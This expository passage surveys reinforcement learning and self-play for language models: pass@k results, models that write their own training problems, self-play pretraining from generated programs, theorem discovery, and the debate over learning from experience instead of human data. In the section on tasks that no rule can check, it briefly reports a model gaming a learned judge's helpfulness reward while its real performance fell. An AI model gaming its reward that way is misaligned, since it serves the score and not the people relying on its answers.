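| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| After the first examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| After RL | 74.0% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
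| After 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

The model that scored 59.0% on the AIME had started again from the base model, which scored 15.6%, and had been trained on a few thousand edited solutions but not yet with RL. Those solutions closed most of the gap between the base model's score and 77.9%, so the drop to 59.0% does not show that human examples harmed performance.

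The results give mixed support to the idea that human patterns of reasoning hold a model back. DeepSeek-R1 did much better than DeepSeek-R1-Zero at programming and slightly better on the AIME, but scored lower than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the Chinese competition. The two models differed in too many ways to show whether the style of the examples was responsible.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

If a few thousand examples can raise a score that far, the base model may already have had most of the skills it needed. To investigate this, researchers compare models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

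pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that usually fails on its first attempt may still solve a problem if it can try many times. If it has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@64, the probability that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. With 256 attempts, the probability is over 99%.

A model can have a higher pass@1 than another and a lower pass@k. Imagine that RL raises the chance of solving problem A from 30% to 90%, but lowers the chance of solving problem B from 2% to zero. The average scores on the two problems are:

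| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if something else picks out the correct attempts.

DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% on the 2024 AIME. The most common of its 64 answers was correct for 86.7% of the problems. Even after extensive RL, it still solved some problems only occasionally.

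### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared several families of base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made solutions the base models could already produce more likely, while narrowing the range of problems the models could solve.

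They also found that a model could learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A base model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL, but a model of the same size and family reached 72.6% by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, without any RL of its own.

A high pass@k can come from luck. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' reasoning on hard problems, and found valid solutions as well as lucky ones. The pattern also appeared on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing.

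A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as an ability. A language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any proof. Even AlphaZero's untrained network could have played a perfect game of chess by chance, without any skill at chess. It is more useful to test whether the base model can succeed within a realistic number of attempts.

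The training method suggests why RL would at first mostly strengthen abilities the model already has. With GRPO, a model learns from a question only if at least one answer in the group is correct. If the model answers a hard question correctly once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of its groups of 16 answers contain a correct one. But practice on easier questions might raise its success rate on the hard one to 5%, and then 56% of groups would contain a correct answer. With enough training time and a suitable range of problems, the model could learn to solve problems that it could almost never solve at first.

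*ProRL* (2025), a study from the chip company Nvidia, tested longer training. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They periodically reset the reference copy so that the penalty would not limit the model's progress. The trained model solved some tasks on which the starting model had failed in every attempt, and the range of problems it could solve tended to grow most where the starting model had been weakest.

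*ProRL* is good evidence against the claim that RL can never extend a model's range. However, its starting model had already learned from reasoning examples in DeepSeek-R1's answers. The result is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues found. RL may mainly improve reliability where a base model is already strong, and add new skills more slowly where earlier training gave poor coverage.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's initial ability still matters. The experiment used recent programming problems that a model with 8 billion parameters had solved at least once in 512 attempts, but less than 70% of the time. The model then practised on related problems that it wrote itself, and its average accuracy rose by 35 percentage points, even with no checker for the original problem. Accuracy did not improve on problems that the model had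 almost never solved before this practice.

The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a language model can solve, but not easily. Models have since solved open mathematical problems, so they can't have copied all their solutions from published ones. But nobody knows how many attempts their base models would have needed to solve the same problems.

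### Models that write their own problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on tens of thousands of questions for which people had supplied answers. As a model improves, more of these questions become too easy to teach it anything. In Go, self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves too. For language models, researchers have tried to get the same effect by having one copy of a model write problems for another.

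Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model do both jobs in programming. The loop works like this:

1. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program and records the output. This also rejects programs that fail.
3. As the solver, the model gets part of this information and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
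4. The computer checks the answers. The solver earns a reward for correct ones, and the proposer earns a reward if the problem was neither too easy nor impossible.

Running the program determines the correct answer, so the model never has to evaluate its own work. Zhao and colleagues report that their model outperformed earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems supplied by people.

*R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) used two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, without the computer check. The solver answers each of the challenger's problems several times, and the most common answer becomes the label for training. One small model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks.

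Researchers often call this training from "zero data", meaning that people supplied no training problems or answers. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned without human data, the models in these studies had already been trained on enormous amounts of human text, from which they learned what a mathematics or programming problem looks like.

### Rewarding problems of useful difficulty

A proposer that earned a reward whenever the solver failed would write impossible problems. One that earned a reward whenever the solver succeeded would write trivial ones. Designers therefore reward problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Yoshiyama and colleagues use:

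reward = 1 − 2 · |success rate − ½|

*R-Zero* uses a similar formula. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, favour harder problems. If k of n attempts succeed, and k is neither 0 nor n, the main part of their reward is (n − k)/(n − 1). With eight attempts, the two rules give:

| Successful attempts | *Test-Time Self-Play* | *π-Play* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
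| 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gets the strongest signal from problems the solver answers correctly half the time, because right and wrong answers are then equally common. Favouring problems it solves less often makes training more challenging, but may also select flawed problems on which a correct answer is mostly luck.

*π-Play* trains models to answer questions by searching for information. The proposer starts from facts it has found and works backwards to a question, so it has a record of how to reach the answer. A teacher copy of the model receives that record and guides the student word by word, which gives much more information than a single reward at the end. On seven tests, the trained models scored between 1.5 and 5.4 points higher on average than models of the same size trained on questions supplied by people. The models used a search engine,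 so they could draw on human writing throughout.

*LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026) applied the idea to questions about very long texts. Few of the questions the models wrote were useful for training. One model always answered 69% of its own questions correctly and always failed another 13%, which left 18% to train on. A larger model kept just 13% of its questions for training. Training raised the two models' average scores on five tests by 2.7 and 1.0 points, slightly more than training on questions built from existing documents did.

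### Narrow problems and wrong labels

Self-written problems tend to become repetitive. Once a proposer finds a type of problem that earns a high reward, RL makes it write more of that type. Yoshiyama and colleagues say that self-written problems often cover only a small part of the range of possible problems, and that the base model's existing abilities often limit how much it can learn from them.

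*R-Zero* tries to prevent this by penalizing repetition. It groups problems that share much of their wording and reduces each problem's reward in proportion to the size of its group. If 40 of 100 problems are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.4 times a constant. A proposer could still avoid the penalty by rewording the same idea.

Majority voting can also reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but five of the model's ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are something else. The vote labels 12 as correct, so training makes the model more likely to repeat its mistake and less likely to give the right answer. The question also counts as an ideal one for the proposer to generate, because half of the answers match the label, even though the answers may be split because the question is ambiguous.

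This is a serious risk because the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of their labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Voting strengthens shared mistakes, as with the chess models trained on weak players' games, and copies of one language model probably make many of the same mistakes.

Several methods avoid the vote by fixing the answer before the solver sees the question. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, the proposer first writes a program, and a computer runs it to get the answers to a set of test inputs. The model then writes the question to match what the program actually does. For a problem about finding the largest number that divides a group of K numbers in a list, the proposer produced these simpler problems:

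- Find the largest whole number that divides at least K numbers in the list.
- For every possible divisor, count how many numbers in the list it divides.
- For each number in the list, find its largest divisor that also divides at least K numbers.

The last one is nearly the original problem. AlphaProof had also practised on variants of a hard problem, but people supplied that problem in a form Lean could check. Here, only the practice problems need a checker.

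Wan and Chen use a similar order for long texts. The model first invents people and organizations, facts about them, and a question with its answer. It then spreads the facts over eight long documents and adds misleading details. A program discards the question if the answer no longer appears in the text. Two documents may still contradict each other, and Wan and Chen found that the questions the model always failed often had this fault.

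### Bringing outside information back in

A proposer and a solver with the same knowledge can learn little from each other. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPADE* that a model in this position can't set challenges beyond what it already knows and tends to amplify its own errors. To address this, they gave the proposer documents from a large collection of human text and a record of its previous problems.

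The proposer in *SPADE* writes whole environments instead of single questions. An environment is a program that responds to each action and awards points, such as a word game with six guesses and feedback on every letter. The proposer also writes a hint, and its reward is:

reward = (solver's score with the hint) − (solver's score without it)

If the solver succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the reward is 0.6. The reward is zero for impossible tasks, where the hint doesn't help, and for trivial tasks, where the solver succeeds without it. This rule improves on the success rate alone because it gives some evidence that a difficult task has a solution the model can understand.

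A model with 30 billion parameters scored 5.3 points higher on average across eight tests than the best alternative trained on a fixed set of environments. It also improved at using software tools. Liu and colleagues found that both the documents and the record of earlier problems were critical, so their method for addressing the limits of self-written problems depended partly on adding more human text.

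### Tasks that no rule can check

All these methods need a way to decide which answers are right. No rule can do that for an essay or a piece of advice, so researchers usually train another model to judge the answers. The model that writes the answers may then learn to get higher scores from the judge instead of giving better answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a case where a model's reward for helpfulness kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. The team therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final round of RL.

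A judge that never changes also limits progress, because it can't reward improvements that it doesn't recognize. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, trained the judge together with the challenger and solver. The judge can't learn from its own scores without reinforcing its biases, so they gave it pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer questions well.
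- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task should beat one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The second kind of pair gives the judge examples of answers better than the solver usually produces, much as AlphaZero's search gives its network a target better than the network's first guess. However, the ranking in either kind of pair could be wrong. For example, if a task does not divide neatly into parts, the assembled answer could be worse.

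*J-Zero* outperformed earlier self-training methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the other methods began to get worse after two. Performance was lower when the judge stayed fixed, which suggests that much of the gain came from training the judge.

Chu and colleagues also describe their method as using zero data, but the judge was a model that other developers had already trained to score answers, so people's preferences had entered the system before the first round. Ten rounds are a clear improvement on two, though still too few to show that the judge and solver won't eventually drift towards answers that score well but don't satisfy people.

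### Lessons from game-playing programs

A language model can also learn from a program that learned without human text. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues trained programs similar to MuZero on board games through self-play. They then turned the programs' searches into written explanations of the best move, a plausible alternative and the opponent's likely reply. They replayed each sequence of moves in a game simulator to confirm that the moves were legal and the board descriptions were accurate.

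A language model with 4 billion parameters was trained on these explanations and on simple questions about the positions. Its success rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. Its average score on six mathematics tests also rose, from 24.1 to 36.6, although the training included no mathematics problems.

Unlike a model that labels its own answers, the game programs don't share the language model's mistakes. The new knowledge came from search and self-play. The language model had already read a great deal of mathematics, so the explanations may mainly have taught it to compare alternatives and work through a problem before answering, rather than new mathematics. The size of the gain also depended on which language model Molfetta and colleagues started with.

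## A sequence model trained only on data it generated

Language models that generate their own practice problems are first trained on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead trained two networks from random parameters, using only data from programs that one of the networks generated. They then tested whether the other network could predict real text, images and sound.

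### A generator and a learner

Both networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict each byte of the output from the bytes before it. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. Text, pictures and recordings can be stored as bytes, so the team could test the same learner on all of them.

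The generator writes programs in a variant of Brainfuck, a programming language with eight basic instructions that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. With unlimited memory and time, these instructions can express any computation. The team made every string of instructions a valid program. Unmatched brackets do nothing, numbers wrap round from 255 to 0, and the computer stops programs that run too long. As a result, a generator that starts by writing at random produces usable data from the first round.

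Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds older programs and slightly altered copies of successful ones.
2. A computer runs all of them.
3. The learner takes one training step on the outputs.
4. Each program receives a reward based on its effect on the learner, and RL makes the generator more likely to write programs with high rewards.

### A program that multiplies by three

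One of the generator's programs is `+[.L>]`. All memory cells start at zero, and the instructions mean:

- `+` adds 1 to the current cell
- `[` and `]` repeat the instructions between them until the current cell is zero
- `.` outputs the number in the current cell
- `L` clears the current cell and adds three times its value to the cell on its right
- `>` moves one cell to the right

The first instruction sets the first cell to 1. The loop then runs as follows:

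| Pass | Output | Value placed in the next cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 81 | 243 |
| 6 | 243 | 729 − 512 = 217 |

The numbers are always odd, so no cell is zero at the end of a pass, and the program runs until it reaches the output limit. To predict the sequence, the learner has to work out from the first few bytes that each byte is three times the one before, with wrapping.

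Programs that multiply by a fixed number had appeared by round 256. By round 512 the generator had also produced Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues then drew 164 million programs at random, about the number that 160,000 rounds would produce. These programs produced sequences with a constant difference, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none of the other four kinds.

The team made the search easier by adding ten shortcuts, including `L`, partly because people often use the same patterns when they write Brainfuck. The random programs could use the shortcuts too, so the shortcuts don't explain the difference. It is still unknown whether these sequences are what helps the learner predict natural data.

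### Why difficulty is a poor reward

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner found hard to predict. But a program can read random bytes and print them. The learner's average prediction loss on random bytes is at least 8 bits per byte, however long it trains, so such a program would keep receiving a high reward even though the learner could learn nothing from it.

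The reward they chose depends on whether a program's output would continue the learner's recent progress:

r = |∇L(y) · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here L(y) is the learner's prediction loss on the output y, and the gradient ∇L(y) shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. The learner's current parameters are θ_now, and θ_past are its parameters from halfway through the training so far. P scales each parameter by the size of the step the training method would take.

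Suppose the learner had only two parameters, P made no difference, and θ_past − θ_now was (0.4, 0.1). Three outputs might then give:

| Output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.006 |
| Random bytes | (0.1, −0.5) | 0.01 |
| New, but related to recent learning | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.35 |

An output the model has already learned to predict produces almost no gradient. Random bytes can produce a large gradient, but it points in a different direction each time, so its effects mostly cancel out over many rounds. Updates that apply to many programs add up and make up most of the difference between θ_past and θ_now.

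The team tested variations of the reward on learners with one million parameters. The scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better and a learner that considered every byte equally likely would score 8:

| Training | Text | C code | Melodies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward | 5.34 | 4.16 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| Progress measured over one round | 6.39 | 4.95 | 3.35 | 7.22 |
| Rewards shuffled between programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
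| Reward reversed | 10.62 | 10.60 | 11.00 | 10.59 |
| Random programs, no generator | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.09 | 7.83 |

Cowsik and colleagues rightly conclude from the shuffled rewards that it matters which programs are rewarded. But about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs remained after shuffling on text and melodies, and over a third on images, so much of the gain must come from other parts of the procedure. One candidate is the archive of programs to alter, which is designed to keep a variety of program lengths and loop depths.

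### Predicting natural data

The main tests used web text, computer code, formal proofs, small photographs, speech, classical melodies and human DNA. The learner's parameters stayed fixed, though it could pick up patterns from earlier in the same sequence. Its loss fell predictably as the team spent more computation C on self-play:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is a floor that more computation can't lower. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about 25% of the distance to the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. For most other kinds of data, the self-play values were also similar to published ones or somewhat higher.

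A learner can have a similar α to a model trained on text and still predict text less well, because its floor can be much higher. A score of 5.34 bits per byte is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes each time. Larger learners did better.

The small learner could have reached its DNA score of 2.29 bits just by learning that letters tend to stay in the same case for long stretches. The data uses eight symbols, the four DNA letters in upper and lower case, so a model that guessed uniformly among them would score 3 bits. A model that predicted the case perfectly but guessed the letter at random would score 2 bits.

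Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with two fixed sources of artificial data. One was random programs, which *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) had used to train networks. Learners trained on random programs improved much more slowly than those trained through self-play, so access to every possible program is not enough without a way to choose between them.

The other source was random grammars, which are small sets of rules for building strings with parts nested inside other parts, like clauses in a sentence. Training on grammars worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images, music and speech. By choosing grammars, people had in effect put some information about how language is organized into the training data.

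*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) reports the closest earlier result. Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters, often several times, and trained a transformer on the output. The random networks did not adapt to the transformer. The transformer still predicted Wikipedia and code better than a simple method that counts which characters tend to follow the last few, but it failed on some easy artificial tasks, such as predicting six random bits repeated in reverse.

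### Learning from examples in the prompt

Cowsik and colleagues also gave the learner prompts with several solved examples followed by a new question. After enough examples, it was almost always right when reversing a string, looking up the value paired with a key, or tracking a stack (a list from which the last item added is the first removed). It also learned to find the largest or smallest of several bytes and to add two bytes. The model trained on random programs learned almost none of this, and the one trained on grammars did well only at looking up values.

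In the addition task, sums wrap round at 256, so 200 + 100 gives 44. With no examples, the learner predicted bytes that are common in general, then began copying earlier bytes. After about four examples it got the lower half of the answer's binary digits right, and after eight it got the upper half right too. The learner had probably seen addition in its training programs, but it still had to infer from the examples that the task was addition.

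### Universal structure and contingent facts

Bloem argues that a model can learn about the world from a program's output, even though computation can't add information about the world, because the amount of information is the wrong measure of how useful data is for training. Random noise contains the most information per byte and is almost useless for training. Passing it through a computation adds structure, and some kinds of structure also occur in real data.

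Cowsik and colleagues call this universal structure, which includes copying, recursion and the nesting of parts within parts. Contingent information is specific to one world or dataset, such as the spelling of English words or the capital of France. A learner can get universal structure from computation, but it needs data from the world to learn contingent facts. After a name has appeared several times on a page, the learner can complete it from the first few letters, but it can't know a name it has never seen.

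They express the distinction by extending a standard formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the number of parameters, D_c is the amount of contingent information the model has learned from, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. A, B, C and the exponents are constants. Self-play increases only D_u, so the contingent term stays fixed and raises the minimum loss the model can reach.

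The formula fits the results, but the experiments did not measure D_c and D_u separately. Because the values of α are similar, Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. That argument is fairly weak because the values could agree by chance. One depends on how fast self-play produces universal structure, and the other on how fast natural data supplies it.

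### Size, tuning and later training on real data

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at larger sizes. Natural data also influenced the experiments indirectly, because the team chose settings such as the learning rate by testing models on text and DNA, though it never used this data to update parameters. The team tuned the random-program models with the same data, so the tuning doesn't explain self-play's advantage over those models.

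Cowsik and colleagues see self-play as a possible addition to natural data. In one test, they continued training a self-play learner on real data and compared it with a network that started from random parameters. The self-play learner needed 421 million bytes instead of 588 million to finish learning from images, and 320 million instead of 496 million for sound. By the end, its advantage in accuracy had narrowed considerably. These figures exclude the self-play training itself, and leaving it out would be fair if many later models shared the same starting point.

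Evidence on similar methods suggests caution. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained models on grids of cells that change according to random rules. This improved later language modelling by up to 6%. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a gain of 5.4%, but it disappeared when they changed how they set the networks' initial parameters. When they counted the computation used for the artificial data, using the same amount on ordinary text worked at least as well in almost every test. When they didn't count it, artificial data helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion.

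Stern and colleagues did not test self-play, which might produce more useful data than their fixed sources. But Cowsik and colleagues' test on text used only about 255 million bytes, repeated many times, an amount well within the range where other artificial data also helped.

### Formal mathematics from axioms

Formal mathematics suits learning from scratch because the axioms and rules of inference determine what can be proved, so there is no need to collect facts about the world. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a program that starts with random parameters and the axioms of one subject, such as arithmetic. It writes conjectures and tries to prove them with a tree search, then trains on the results. A filter on its output ensures that every conjecture is a well-formed statement.

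Minimo is designed to generate conjectures that are hard but provable. Difficulty works as a target because the program must also find a proof, which rules out conjectures that are hard only because they can't be proved.

Most early conjectures are false or too hard, so Minimo also learns from failed searches. While trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for example, it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 and then train as if that had been the goal. Minimo ended up writing only easy conjectures when it trained without this step. The full version got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a game that teaches formal proof, although it had trained on neither.

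Minimo's conjectures became longer rather than deeper. One of the hardest it proved, about a group with identity e, was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). This amounts to little more than the fact that multiplying by the identity changes nothing. Poesia and colleagues attribute the problem to Minimo not building a library of theorems, which means it has to prove everything directly from the axioms. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* extends the method by favouring theorems that help with later proofs.

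In *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, Gauthier and Urban (2025) gave their program problems about integer sequences but no solutions. The program had to invent the intermediate statements needed for proofs by induction. It solved 5,565 of the 16,197 problems, while three standard provers together solved 2,265 with a minute for each problem.

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a program that built the kind of library Minimo lacked. The program began with three axioms of logic and one rule of inference. It selected general theorems that it had proved once but could not reliably prove again, and made each available as a single step in later proofs. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 30% of a set of 30 textbook problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23% of the set with one attempt per problem, and did better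 when given the program's library of 38 theorems.

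## The argument over experience as a replacement for human data

Axioms define everything a theorem-proving program has to learn, as the rules do in Go. Most useful work, such as treating a patient or teaching a language, has no such definition. In April 2025, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems could learn this kind of work from experience too. They predicted that agents (systems that take actions towards a goal) will reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from the results of what they do.

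### Why Silver and Sutton want a new source of data

They say that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will use up the whole stock of public text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032.

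Silver and Sutton think more human data would not be enough, because a theorem nobody has proved isn't in any collection of human writing. In physics, for example, a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's laws. People got from each way of thinking to the next by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems must do the same. This is a better argument for experiments than for leaving out human data, since the physicists who replaced Newton's laws had learned them first.

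They propose four changes to the way language models work:

- An agent would learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- It would act directly on computers, laboratory equipment and other parts of the world, as well as exchanging text with people.
- Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions.
- It would develop its own ways of reasoning, which need not resemble human language.

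The change to rewards matters most to Silver and Sutton's argument. If a system is trained on an expert's scores for cake recipes, and the expert only reads the recipes, the system can't learn to prefer one that the expert underrates. It can if it is trained on reports from people who ate the cakes. Both methods use human opinions, but the second bases them on the result of following the recipe. Silver and Sutton call rewards like the expert's scores "prejudgement" and say they usually put a firm limit on performance.

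"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example of learning from experience in mathematics. By the paper's count, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more, or a thousand for each human one. This count excludes the code and mathematical text that AlphaProof's network was first trained on, as well as the problems written by people. AlphaProof therefore shows that experience can take a system well beyond its human data, but not that the system could have started without that data.

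### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup. Fortune (2026) reported that many people saw him as one of the most dogmatic advocates of RL, who believed it was the only way to create AI that surpasses human knowledge. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

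*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pretraining. That is stricter than Silver and Sutton's paper, which counts AlphaProof and DeepSeek's models as early signs of the shift to learning from experience, although both started from human text.

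Ineffable has not yet shown that this works. FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026), an apparently machine-written forecast, reports that the company had published no paper, benchmark or demonstration as of November 2026. Silver has predicted "extremely strong evidence" by about October 2027. According to the forecast, the agents will first learn in large simulated worlds with realistic physics and millions of other agents, where the company hopes that simple objectives will lead to trade, communication and tool use.

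The team knows how hard training without human data can be. Three of the researchers who joined in 2026, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. A test version of AlphaStar trained without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent in StarCraft II.

Sutton has started a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They explained their plans in an August 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed accepts pretraining, but objects that a language model's parameters stop changing once people start using it.

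Continuing to train the model doesn't work well, because learning from one new example can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton's remedy is to give each parameter its own learned step size, so that most parameters barely move when a new example arrives. The system would also keep adding new units with random parameters, and ordinary training would then determine which are useful.

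### Sutton's objection to synthetic data

When text runs short, developers can train on synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a program or another model. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "just a big mistake". He and Javed gave two main reasons.

Javed argued that people still have to decide what data to generate. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who knew what the right training data looked like. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that the model's loss shows which data helped. Javed replied that if the engineers went on holiday, nobody would produce the next dataset.

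The experiment on self-play pretraining partly answers him, because its generator learned which programs helped the learner without a person choosing between them. But those programs contained no facts about the world, so the experiment doesn't answer Sutton's own objection that the world is far too complex to simulate. He gave other people's thoughts as the clearest case. Agents trained by self-play in the game Overcooked kept bumping into their human partners, which is a small example of what can go wrong.

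Huang pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the simulator's errors, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. The drone Swift fits his description of current practice, since its engineers used 50 seconds of real flight to correct the simulator. MuZero is closer to what he wants, because in 2019 it learned a model of its environment and then planned with it. Sutton therefore went too far when he said that no system has done this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. MuZero's model predicts one move at a time, whereas a person planning a trip thinks in larger units, such as catching a flight.

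The Next Web contrasts two experimental results. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when developers add it to the human data they already have. Developers also use synthetic data on a large scale. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion. Synthetic data can clearly be useful, but these results provide little evidence about whether it can teach a model about other minds or unfamiliar physical conditions.

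The dispute also depends on what counts as synthetic data. AlphaZero's games are synthetic data in the ordinary sense, and Sutton told his interviewers that AlphaZero's success made him feel vindicated. His paper with Silver argues more narrowly that any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data will fall behind as the learner improves. This narrower objection is easier to defend, since even language models that write their own questions need a reward that keeps adjusting the difficulty.

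### Cheap simulators and clear rewards

Silver and Sutton concede much of the case against them. They write that earlier RL systems succeeded at problems with a simulator and a precise reward, but not at open-ended problems in the real world. Language models became dominant because human text covers a huge variety of tasks. In the podcast, Sutton said that the systems for Go and mathematics succeeded because people know exactly what each move or proof step does.

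AlphaGo Zero got 4.9 million game results in about three days. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is an agent that helps people learn Spanish, with exam results as its reward. If each student takes one exam a year, the agent would need 4.9 million students to get as many results in a year. Weekly quizzes would provide feedback sooner, but they are less reliable measures of whether someone has learned Spanish.

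A pretrained model needs fewer trials because it can already give a sensible lesson. A system with random parameters would first have to discover words, grammar and students' habits, and few students would keep taking lessons while it did. AlphaProof's designers started with human text and proofs for a similar reason.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has made the best-known case for starting from text. According to The Next Web's summary, he argues that language models are more like ghosts distilled from human writing than animals that grow up through experience, and that training them further is a legitimate path. Alfred Lin, Huang's colleague at Sequoia, similarly told Sutton that people today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but school gives them the knowledge of all the generations in between much faster than they could acquire it themselves.

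Sutton replied that animals aren't given examples of how to move their muscles, and that school is a small and recent part of human learning. But he also said that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends", and Javed agreed that an agent should learn from human culture as part of its experience. They therefore disagree with Lin less than it first appears. Ineffable takes a more radical position by refusing to use pretraining at all.

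Sutton's own examples support a less strict view. In a speech reported by The Decoder, he named AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model, as systems capable of "true discovery". AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements and Claude Code from human text, but all five have some way of evaluating their results.

### The proofs of November 2026

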